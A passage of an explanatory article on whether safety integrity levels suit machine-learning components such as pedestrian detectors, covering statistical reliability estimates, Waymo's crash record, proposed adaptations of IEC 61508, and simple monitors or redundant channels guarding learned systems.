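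That may partly explain why the estimates are so far below the test errors. If the data represent the operational profile, the held-out test and the model estimate the same quantity, yet on the sparse data the test's estimate is nearly ten times the model's. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of the classifiers, which give consistent answers when the input changes slightly, but those answers can be consistently wrong.

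The upper bounds also look too low. The paper lists a variance of 0.000004 for the first example, which its formula turns into an upper bound of about 0.88%, not the published 0.49%. The published bounds match the formula only if the figures in the variance column are standard deviations. Even 0.88% is well below the test error of 1.8%.

For photographs, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images into a few numbers that describe their main features, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of small regions. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. They first identified hazards, such as the vehicle coming too close to the equipment, and used a fault tree to link the classifier's mistakes to them. The estimates stabilised as they tested more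 regions. They wanted to base the safety target on human divers' performance but found too little data.

Dong and colleagues also tested a real ground vehicle that recognizes traffic signs. Training its detector to resist small changes to the image lowered its average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a poor trade-off can make the detector less reliable overall.

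The method's main advantage is that it shows where the errors are and how much each region adds to the total. The failure rates it has estimated so far, about one error in 100 to 200 inputs on the artificial data, are far higher than a high SIL allows. Testing more cells would narrow the interval, but it could not correct a wrong assumption about the empty cells.

### What simulated hours are worth

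Simulation can supply many more test hours, but developers would have to show that the failure rate in the simulator applies to the road. A thousand computers, each simulating driving at ten times normal speed, would complete the 300 million failure-free hours needed for SIL 4 in about three and a half years.

The simulator has to present situations as often as they occur in use, or the developers have to know the real frequencies and adjust for them. Its images also have to cause the same detector mistakes as real ones. Developers can check this by filming real scenes, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the results scene by scene. Comparing totals is not enough, because the detector could miss ten of 1,000 real scenes and ten of their simulated copies, but not the same ten.

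Simulated people must also behave realistically. A simulation overstates a car's safety if pedestrians always stop when the car approaches, and understates it if they never react.

The hardest thing to show about a simulator is that it includes every important cause of failure. A simulator built for the ship whose radar had a hidden dependence on GPS would probably have omitted that dependence, so no amount of simulated sailing would have revealed the fault. The real failure rate is the sum of the rate from causes the simulator includes and the rate from causes it omits, and simulation can reduce uncertainty only about the first.

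Suppose a company has driven a million real hours without a dangerous failure. It can then be 95% confident that causes missing from the simulator produce fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. A billion failure-free simulated hours would not lower that bound. Lowering it to the SIL 4 limit by driving would take 300 million real hours, the testing that simulation was meant to replace. Analysis of the design may rule out some of the missing causes, but the company would then be relying on development rigor again.

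Dong and colleagues ran their underwater vehicle experiments only in simulation. They modeled a real wave tank at its true size, collected training images in a larger simulated pool and added random noise so that no two missions were the same. They expected the results to carry over to real tanks, but their estimates describe only a simulated tank with six kinds of object in it.

Simulation is much better for finding faults than for estimating how rare they are. If the simulated car hits a person in a wheelchair, the developers have learned something useful even if the simulator shows wheelchairs far too often.

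### What driverless cars have done on the road

Real driving avoids most of these problems because the conditions on the streets are the operational profile. The newest published comparison comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. The human baseline comes from police reports of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts this baseline for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police, but it does not make this correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

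The table gives the number of crashes that Waymo's published percentages imply. Its intervals treat the human rate as exact and use the standard method for counts of rare events, as Waymo does for its own crash rates:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 82% (79% to 85%) |
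| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The result for injuries does not depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers report to the police. The estimate rests on 64 Waymo crashes, so chance alone gives a range of about 60% to 76%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human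 drivers. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human crash rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, too few for the 4% difference to mean much.

The researchers acknowledge that the study has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not operate during the study. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which lowers the number of people who could be injured. The researchers had to review crash descriptions manually to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported, and they warn that this cannot continue as fleets grow. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said current data collection is not good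 enough to monitor a large expansion.

Other critics in the Infobae article say the baseline includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

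Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* mentions two of the remaining differences, both acknowledged by Waymo: it hardly ever snows where the cars drive, and the comparison does not match the time of day. These differences make the exact percentages uncertain but are unlikely to explain a reduction as large as 80% on the streets where Waymo operates.

### From miles to failure rates

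At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Even with no crashes, that many hours would support only a claim of fewer than 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. Meeting the SIL 4 limit would require 6 billion miles without a crash. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo added 50 million miles in one quarter. At that pace, Waymo would need nearly 30 more years to reach that total.

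Crashes are not the same as dangerous failures. Other drivers' mistakes caused some of the 183 injury crashes, and a car can fail dangerously without hitting anyone. The count also covers the whole vehicle, including brakes and steering that the makers may have developed to ASIL D, so it cannot show that the detector would have been safe without that work.

The record provides much stronger evidence for a comparison with human drivers, who would have had a serious crash about once in 230,000 hours on the same assumptions. SIL 4 requires a rate more than 400 times lower than that. The data are enough to show that Waymo's rate of serious crashes is well below the human rate.

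Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show that they have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three or four over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo had had none, we could be 95% confident only that its rate was below 1.1 per 100 million miles, the lower end of the human range. The comparison is also rough, because the national figure includes freeways and country roads.

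Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data*, a news article about Waymo in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove away. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still belongs in a count that ignores fault. Counting one fatal crash raises the bound to about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

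Showing that the cars' fatal crash rate is half the human rate, or about 0.63 per 100 million miles, would take about 480 million miles without a fatal crash. But at that rate the cars would be expected to have about three fatal crashes in 480 million miles, with only a 5% chance of having none. A company whose cars are exactly as safe as it claims will therefore usually need far more miles than the formula gives.

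Waymo says it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its system is ready. It calls its road record retrospective validation and does not present it as the basis for deployment. Someone had to approve the first driverless mile before any such record existed.

### Software updates and changing routes

According to Auto.cz, the 271.3 million miles go back to 2019, and Waymo has changed its software and where it drives since then. A failure rate calculated from the whole record is therefore an average across software versions, many of which are no longer in use.

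A large record can therefore hide a worse new version. Suppose earlier versions had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 221 million miles, and an update doubled that rate over the next 50 million. The rate for the whole record would be 0.71, less than a fifth above the old rate, even though the current version's rate is twice as high.

The cautious alternative is to count only the miles driven since the last change. If the last change was three months ago and the cars had since driven 50 million miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on their serious crash rate would be 6 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers is about 21, so a company could still show fairly quickly that a new version has fewer serious crashes than they do. The same miles would be almost useless for comparing deaths, because the upper bound would be about five times the human death rate.

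Most updates probably change little, so discarding all earlier miles after each one wastes good evidence. But somebody has to show that a change was minor, which is difficult for a retrained network. Waymo's published results have at least been steady. Waymo (2026), which covers 220 million miles through March 2026, reports reductions of 82% for injury crashes and 94% for serious ones, almost the same as in the edition ending three months later. However, the two editions share most of their miles, so they would look similar even if the newest software were somewhat worse.

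The driving also changes. The March edition was the first to include Atlanta, and in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction zones, as *Data* reports. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it gives no evidence about how safe the cars will be when they return to freeways.

### Who bears the remaining risk

Positive risk balance, the criterion that Waymo and Cruise promoted, combines everyone's risk into one total. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total can hide risk that has moved from one group to another. Suppose that human drivers injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a given distance, and that driverless cars injure 10 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries fall by 60%, but pedestrians, who don't benefit from riding in the car, face 50% more risk.

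Koopman and Widen therefore want a vehicle to meet several constraints. It should keep total harm down, and it should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would count as negligence in a human driver. Under their definition, a good average cannot make up for breaking one of these constraints, so a vehicle with an excellent injury record would still be unsafe if it habitually rolled through stop signs.

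Waymo's figures are a partial check on whether its cars have shifted risk from their passengers to other road users. By Waymo's count, its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. The figures were 9 against 65 for cyclists and 8 against 43 for motorcyclists. Even at the unfavorable end of the 95% intervals, the reductions are about 84%, 74% and 63%. There is no sign of such a shift onto any of these three groups on these streets.

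Smaller groups of pedestrians could still be at greater risk than with human drivers. If wheelchair users make up 1% of injured pedestrians, human drivers would have injured about one over this distance. If three of Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes had involved wheelchair users, their injury rate would have been about triple that with human drivers, but the published reduction for pedestrians would still be 93%. With numbers this small, three crashes could also be chance, so the company would have to test how well its detector recognizes wheelchair users rather than wait for more crash data.

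## Proposals to keep integrity levels and adapt them to machine learning

Engineers who want to keep integrity levels have to decide what a level would require of a component like the pedestrian detector. Some would count its errors among the dangerous failures its SIL allows. Others would keep the levels but write new lists of methods for learned components. A third group would leave the detector without a SIL and give the safety function to a simpler program, which developers can build and check in the ordinary way.

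### Charging errors to the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a hazard analysis treats a control system as a black box. The SIL depends on the harm a wrong action could do and on what other protection exists, regardless of whether the system uses written rules or a neural network. A nursing robot that gives out medicine would surely need a SIL. They say an assistance system normally would not if a person can always override it. That exemption is generous, given that Ladkin mentions at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognize an obstacle and the driver, who was supposed to be watching, did not react.

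The standards assume that rigorous enough development makes systematic failures negligible in hand-written software, so engineers can assign the whole allowance for dangerous failures to the hardware. Braband and Schäbe argue that a learned model keeps making errors at some rate, and that part of the allowance has to cover them. They call these errors random, which describes when the errors occur but not what causes them.

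A rarely used SIL 1 function may fail on up to 0.1 of demands. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of that to the hardware and half to the learned model. A model that is right 99% of the time is well within its share of 0.05, even if every error is dangerous. At SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, so the model's share is 0.00005, and the same model's error rate is 200 times that. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, says that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, which falls short of what the levels require. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the interlocking is SIL 4 and even train door management is SIL 3.

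For functions in continuous use, the result also depends on how often the model makes a decision. Braband and Schäbe's example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Within each class the measurements follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The paper uses only symbols, so suppose that left objects average 0, right objects average 10, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the system calls anything above 5 "right". It then misclassifies a left object with probability

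α = 1 − Φ((5 − 0) ÷ 1) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Suppose also that only this kind of error is dangerous and that every object the system meets is a left one:

| Decisions per hour | Dangerous errors per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | Misses SIL 1 |
| 36,000 (ten a second) | 0.01 | Misses SIL 1 by a factor of 1,000 |

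The classifier is the same in every row. At one decision an hour, it still fits SIL 2 if the hardware uses half of the allowance, because that leaves 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the classifier. The last row overstates the failure rate for a camera, since successive images of one object are not all separate decisions, but a developer would need to know how many images count as separate decisions.

### What happens when the averages are unknown

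Real developers would not know the averages or the standard deviations. They would estimate them from labeled examples, and the estimates could be wrong. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a confidence bound, and they say to choose the bounds that make errors most likely. (Their formulas for the two averages do the opposite. They move the classes apart, which makes errors look rarer.)

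They also charge the budget for the chance that a bound is wrong. If that chance is γ for the average and γ again for the standard deviation, the total charge is

α + 2γ

For the SIL 1 function they suggest α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125, which uses up the 0.05 exactly.

This becomes much harder when the budget is small. At ordinary 95% confidence γ is 0.05, which is 100,000 times the model's share of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at SIL 2 and one decision an hour. The bounds would need something like 99.99999% confidence, or γ = 10⁻⁷. Suppose that the examples happen to give exactly the right average and standard deviation. The total charge per decision is then:

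| Examples of left objects | Only the average is estimated | Both are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No limit | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 100 examples and both values unknown, the developers can claim an error rate no lower than about two in 1,000 decisions. At one decision an hour, that is nearly 200 times the SIL 1 limit, although the classifier is good enough for SIL 2. Even with 10,000 examples, the rate they can claim is just outside the SIL 2 band. Most of the shortfall comes from estimating the standard deviation, because the threshold is five standard deviations away and any error in the estimate is multiplied by five.

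All of this assumes that the bell curve is correct, which the examples can hardly confirm. In 10,000 left objects, the expected number above the threshold is 0.003. If one left object in 10,000 is damaged and reads like a right one, the true error rate is about 350 times higher than the formula gives, and there is a 37% chance that the examples include no damaged object.

Braband and Schäbe admit that nobody can simply assume the distribution, so they call the example academic. They also mention four small data sets the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The sets have almost identical averages and fitted lines, but plotting them shows that a straight line fits only one of them well.

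Their paper ends with a challenge to other researchers. A classifier sorts points with two measurements each into two classes, and nothing is known about how the data arise. The challenge is to find assumptions that can reasonably be checked in practice and that would support an argument that the classifier meets a SIL. If there is no answer, they write, at least some kinds of AI cannot be used for safety. A camera image has thousands or millions of measurements, so the detector's developers face a much harder version of the problem.

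The budget puts a model's errors on the same scale as the rest of the system's failures, and it would stop a company from claiming SIL 3 for a detector that is wrong once in 100 images. But it is only as accurate as the error rate used to calculate it, and it requires the same measurements that the developers who want to drop the levels need. It is most useful for low levels and for functions that rarely have to act.

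### New methods for each level

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence among software techniques for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe think this entry refers to systems that use AI to reconfigure themselves after a fault, which would make them unpredictable, and not to learned components that perform the function from the start. Their reading is plausible, but it still leaves developers of learned components with no list of recommended methods.

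*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from the ExamAI project, considers an approach in which standards bodies would define development steps for a particular kind of AI and write the missing tables of measures to apply at each SIL. For example, a table might recommend a written data specification at every level and a separately collected test set from SIL 3 upward.

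The report's condition for these tables is that, at a given SIL, the new measures should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software. It expresses doubt that AI can meet such a condition in practice, and gives the SIL 4 target as an example. The condition is also hard to check because nobody has measured how effective the traditional measures are. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wants AI developers to borrow from safety engineering but sees major limitations in applying its techniques to AI.

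In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023) propose combining the SIL from the hazard analysis with a rating of the task's complexity. The rating depends on how varied the inputs are and how far the right output is open to interpretation. Developers would use the result, an "AI-SIL", to choose their methods. A component that looks for pedestrians would then need more rigor than one that reads a pressure gauge with the same SIL, whereas the ordinary scheme requires the same rigor for both.

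Requiring more rigor for more varied tasks is sensible, because they leave more room for mistakes that no test has covered. But engineers have the fewest methods that work for these tasks. Raising a detector from level 2 to level 3 helps only if the methods listed for level 3 include one that makes detectors miss fewer people. If buyers already misread a SIL as a failure rate, they will probably misread an AI-SIL the same way, although a higher AI-SIL may mean only that the task is harder.

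Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) start from the system instead of the level. In *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems*, they use a self-enforcing network, a type of neural network that can explain its results, to assess a system and indicate which SIL it could achieve. This could help a team compare designs early. Before the result could be treated as an achieved SIL, someone would need to check the ratings against actual failures.

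### An argument in place of a table

Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Developers who use the method write a structured argument, as in a safety case, and AMLAS provides patterns for building it. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, describe it as a six-stage process, repeated as needed, that produces evidence as developers build the component. The stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

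For the detector, the team might begin with a requirement on the whole car, such as stopping before it hits anyone on a crossing. The team would then work out how far away the detector has to find a person, and how reliably. At the data stage, the team would have to show why the images, including those of people in wheelchairs and people lying down, are suitable for that requirement, which would supply the missing link between a requirement and a data set. One team has already applied the method to a component that detects wildfires from a satellite.

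AMLAS requires developers to argue that their evidence is strong enough for the risk, and two assessors may reasonably disagree about whether it is. AMLAS has no equivalent of the old tables, where an assessor can look up what SIL 3 adds to SIL 2. It also covers only the learned component, so the rest of the vehicle needs other arguments.

A working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club has tried to restore some grading. Its guidance, SCSC (2022), lists objectives for autonomous systems, such as tolerating inputs inconsistent with the training inputs. It discusses how to vary the techniques with the system's criticality and gives a two-level scheme as an example. The group says that the objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and that it does not yet regard them as proven through use.

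### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and Ladkin's criticism

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. It contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin warns that courts may still treat it as the profession's view of good practice.

The report sets out qualitative risk levels for AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardization. The levels depend partly on how a system uses AI and partly on which of three classes its technology falls into. Developers can apply existing safety standards to class I technology. They cannot fully do so for class II, but they can identify extra methods that would achieve the necessary properties. For class III, nobody has yet identified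 enough such methods. A project needs both a class and a SIL, because the class grades how well engineers can assure the technology and the SIL grades how heavily safety depends on it. A large network that recognizes pedestrians probably belongs in class II or III.

Ladkin objects to the way the report divides an AI system into a model and an algorithm. The model holds knowledge, such as how to tell inputs apart, and the algorithm uses it to produce an output, such as a prediction. According to the report, the algorithm must be correct but has no safety role of its own, and developers can often treat it like ordinary software under IEC 61508.

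Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network in its control system. If some of the aircraft's control surfaces stopped working, the network was meant to find another combination of surfaces and engine thrust that did what the pilot wanted. In Ladkin's diagram of such a system, the model represents the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the controller that uses the model is the learned part. This controller outputs commands rather than predictions, and a wrong command can crash the aircraft, so it has a very large safety role and nobody can treat it like ordinary software.

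Part of this objection depends on how one separates the model from the algorithm. A defender of the report could call the network inside the controller "the model" and the code that runs it "the algorithm", as with the pedestrian detector. Ladkin also concedes that the report names a prediction only as an example of an output. His point is stronger for a network that keeps learning in flight, because the code that adjusts its parameters then affects safety directly. He adds that the report never defines "model" or "algorithm", and that the IEC's vocabulary has two different definitions of "algorithm". Assessors need a clear boundary between the two to decide what to treat as ordinary software.

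Ladkin suggests that assessors look at whether a model is accurate, whether it can give a chain of reasoning for its answers (he calls this traceable), and whether the questions put to it have definite answers. "Is the pressure above 2.6 bar?" has a definite answer. A model may still accurately answer a vague question, such as "Does this scan look normal?" These ideas help to show what kind of evidence is possible, but Ladkin leaves open how to derive a risk from them.

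### The next edition of IEC 61508

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly complete. Voting on the first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is due to end on 13 November 2026. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026.

The new edition adopts the classes from TR 5469. In a draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment in 2025, the standard applies to class I without additions. It applies to class II only together with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. This would replace "not recommended" with a route that developers can follow for at least some learned components.

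That route depends on TS 22440, which was unfinished in the spring of 2026. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives examples of application, and the comment period on a committee draft of that part closed on 11 April. Until TS 22440 is complete, a developer of a class II component can know that extra requirements will apply but can't be sure what they are.

Two other changes concern the misreadings that Redmill and others complained about. The new first part clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component achieves, a grade for how well its development guarded against systematic failures. A supplier who followed a SIL 3 process could then claim the capability without claiming the failure rate. IEC is also adding new wording and examples to Annex D, the guidance on judging existing software by its operating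 history. Voting on that part closes on the same day in November.

### Aviation guidance and the question of failure rates

Aviation is developing its own process for learned components. The mailing-list post *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* reported in August 2023 that committees of the American body SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, were jointly drafting ARP 6983. The document would give process guidance that regulators could accept as a way to meet their rules. Its first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service, so it would not cover a network that keeps adapting in flight, as NASA's did.

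The committees wanted to stay broadly in line with a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). That paper covers the first two of the agency's levels of autonomy, which *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes as AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them. The concept paper does not cover the third level, in which AI operates on its own. Its basic unit is a part of the system that contains one or more learned models, and aviation engineers can treat this part much like any other item in their safety analysis.

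Ganesh Pai, who wrote the 2023 post, saw a contradiction in the agency accepting failure rates for these models while holding that software has none.

Pai is right if the agency means that software cannot have a failure rate at all, because a trained model with fixed parameters is software too. If the agency means only what RTCA warns, that a failure rate cannot be inferred from a software level, then it can consistently accept an error rate that developers have measured on a learned model, because that rate comes from the measurement and not from the level.

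Process guidance remains necessary even if the rate is accepted. An aircraft maker can conclude from a 1% error rate on test images that the component cannot perform a critical function alone, but the maker still needs reasons to believe that the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter. Combining process guidance with measured rates is probably the most sensible way to adapt rigor, provided that nobody presents compliance with the guidance as proof of an error rate that only measurement could establish.

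### Giving the safety function to a simpler monitor

Winther and Fredriksen think much of this work may be unnecessary. They distinguish safe AI from the safe use of AI. People usually want a learned component because it performs better than conventional software, and often not for safety reasons. A car can use a neural network for smooth cruise control and rely on something else to avoid collisions.

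Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general reason for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). Testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, so assurance also requires a thorough understanding of how a system works internally, which nobody has for a large neural network. They therefore try to trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler components that engineers understand.

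Braband and Schäbe reach the same conclusion after their own calculations. One of the two ways out they offer is a sufficiently simple conventional system that has the necessary SIL, checks every dangerous decision and blocks the bad ones. (The other is to use AI only where its failures can't hurt anyone.)

In one of the two designs Winther and Fredriksen describe, the plant already has a separate safety function, such as a trip that shuts it down if the pressure gets too high. The developers add a learned controller for everyday operation and keep the old controller as a backup. In each control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and selects which controller will run the next cycle. The learned controller can keep learning during operation because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

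They say that safety is unchanged if the additions do not interfere with the trip, and that any misbehavior by the learned controller is a reliability problem. That is a little too optimistic, because the learned controller could place more demands on the trip. In the plant where overpressures arose 0.1 times a year and the trip could fail on one demand in 2,000, the rate of harmful events was 0.00005 a year. If the learned controller lets the pressure get too high once a year, the rate with the same trip is 0.0005, ten times what the owner and the regulator tolerate. The trip would then have to fail on no more than one demand in 20,000, which is SIL 4. The monitor and the old controller are meant to prevent those extra demands, so the engineers have to show how well they work.

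In the other design there is no separate trip. The monitor and the old controller together have to keep the plant safe, and the developers have to support three claims:

- The monitor notices that the plant is leaving its permitted range and hands over control in time.
- The old controller can then avoid an unsafe state.
- Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

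These claims are manageable for a pressure vessel. A single number, the pressure, shows whether the vessel is safe. If the pressure cannot rise faster than 0.01 bar a second and the monitor takes over at 2.5 bar, the pressure will take at least ten seconds to reach 2.6 bar, and the valve needs only two seconds to open. The monitor may be a few dozen lines of code, which makes formal proofs and independent assessment practical. The second claim needs the most care, because a controller with a long record of normal running may never have had to bring the plant back from the edge of its permitted range.

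This approach keeps the integrity level closest to its original meaning. The hazard analysis sets the SIL, the monitor is assigned that level, and developers apply the existing tables to the monitor, whose software suits those tables. Developers can argue that the monitor would stop the learned controller without knowing the controller's error rate, but they need to know how often the monitor will have to act.

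### When the monitor has to see

Winther and Fredriksen say the second design works only if the system changes slowly enough for the backup to take over. A backup has much less time to do this in a car than on a pressure vessel. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour needs about 14 meters to stop with firm braking. If a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead, the monitor has less than half a second to detect that the learned system is not braking and to take over.

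The monitor must also detect when the car needs to brake. Winther and Fredriksen suggest using radar, lidar and simple rules to avoid collisions, and an antenna cable in the road that the car's sensors can follow to keep it in its lane. Road authorities would have to rebuild the roads to install the cable. The radar and lidar suggestion is more practical, because a monitor that stops the car for any obstacle in its path does not need to recognize a pedestrian.

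A fatal crash in 2018 shows what such a rule could add. An experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin reports that the car's sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking system in favor of its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. A simple monitor that braked for any solid object ahead would not have needed to classify her.

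Such a rule covers only part of driving. It would brake for a plastic bag blowing across a highway, and a driver behind might not react in time. It would not brake for a child on the sidewalk who is about to run after a ball, because the child is not yet in the car's path. A monitor that braked for everyone near the curb would make the car useless in a city. A better monitor would have to tell a child from a lamppost and predict what the child will do next, which is the task that led developers to use a neural network.

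If the monitor uses a network of its own, the SIL passes to that network, and its developers again have to show how often it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, for vehicles that share the road with others, it is hard to build guards that do not themselves depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. Winther and Fredriksen also concede that AI may be the only realistic option in autonomous driving, and that a team that cannot assure it is then stuck.

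Another possibility is human supervision. TR 5469 includes a design in which a person or program monitors the learned function, limits its outputs and can switch to a backup. Myklebust and colleagues present an extended version in which a person supervises with the help of a separate program that checks for unusual inputs and declining performance. This could work in a plant where problems develop over several minutes, but it is too slow when a pedestrian is 20 meters from a vehicle. People are also poor at monitoring machines that rarely require intervention.

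A factory machine or a train can usually stop safely, so a monitor can stop it whenever there is any doubt. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard. A monitor for either vehicle has to choose a safe action as well as detect an unsafe one, and its software becomes more complicated with every case it has to handle.

When a monitor has to rely on difficult perception, engineers can still use two detectors that fail for different reasons. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied obstacle detection for unstaffed freight trains. They concluded from the available performance data that a single machine-learning detector could not reach SIL 3. They propose two independent channels and a voter that reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. Lohn notes that the automotive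 rules similarly allow two independent ASIL B components to meet ASIL D together.

Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels will miss the same obstacle about once in a million. If 5% of the misses have a common cause, such as fog, both will miss about 51 in a million. False alarms also add up, so the train will stop for no reason about twice as often as with one channel.

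Gleirscher and colleagues therefore prefer one channel to use conventional image processing without AI. They also allow two differently trained networks, but this is a weaker choice. Programmers who wrote separate versions of one program still made mistakes that coincided, and two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to have trouble with the same things, such as dark coats.

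## Whether measured performance can guide where effort goes

A team that has not yet trained its pedestrian detector has no errors to count, but it still has to decide how many engineers to assign to the detector and how many to the brakes or the windshield wipers. Integrity levels help with that decision. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), they keep the team from over-designing or under-designing a function. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, write that engineers introduced the levels "as much to manage cost as safety".

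Developers who set safety integrity levels aside need another way to decide where effort goes. A measured failure rate is not enough by itself, and the measure they know best, the average error rate, can be a poor guide.

### How an average misdirects effort

Take an invented example. A detector's test set has 10,000 images, of which 98% show routine scenes and 2% show pedestrians at night. The detector gets 1% of the routine images and 10% of the night images wrong. Suppose also that a night error does 100 times as much harm as a routine one:

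| Scenes | Images | Errors | Harm per error | Total harm | Errors removed by halving | Harm removed by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,800 | 98 | 1 | 98 | 49 | 49 |
| Pedestrians at night | 200 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Halving the routine errors lowers the average error rate by 0.49 percentage points, from 1.18% to 0.69%, while halving the night errors lowers it by 0.10 points. A team that wants a better average will therefore work on routine scenes, although halving the night errors would remove about 20 times as much expected harm.

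An integrity level would not have corrected this mistake, because it applies to the whole detector and both kinds of scene get the same level. The level justifies more work on the detector than on the wipers, but the team still has to decide what that work should be.

### Weighting errors by harm

Developers can reply that the problem is with averaging errors, not with measuring them. They can instead weight each error by its likely harm and try to reduce the weighted total. This directs effort more precisely than the four safety integrity levels can, because it ranks the different kinds of scene that a single component handles.

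Rough weights are enough to set priorities. In the example, the night errors deserve priority if each does more than 4.9 times the harm of a routine error, so the priority is the same whether the true figure is 50 or 200. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on software with machine learning, similarly describes rough categories such as "mild" and "very severe" as good enough for ranking most hazards.

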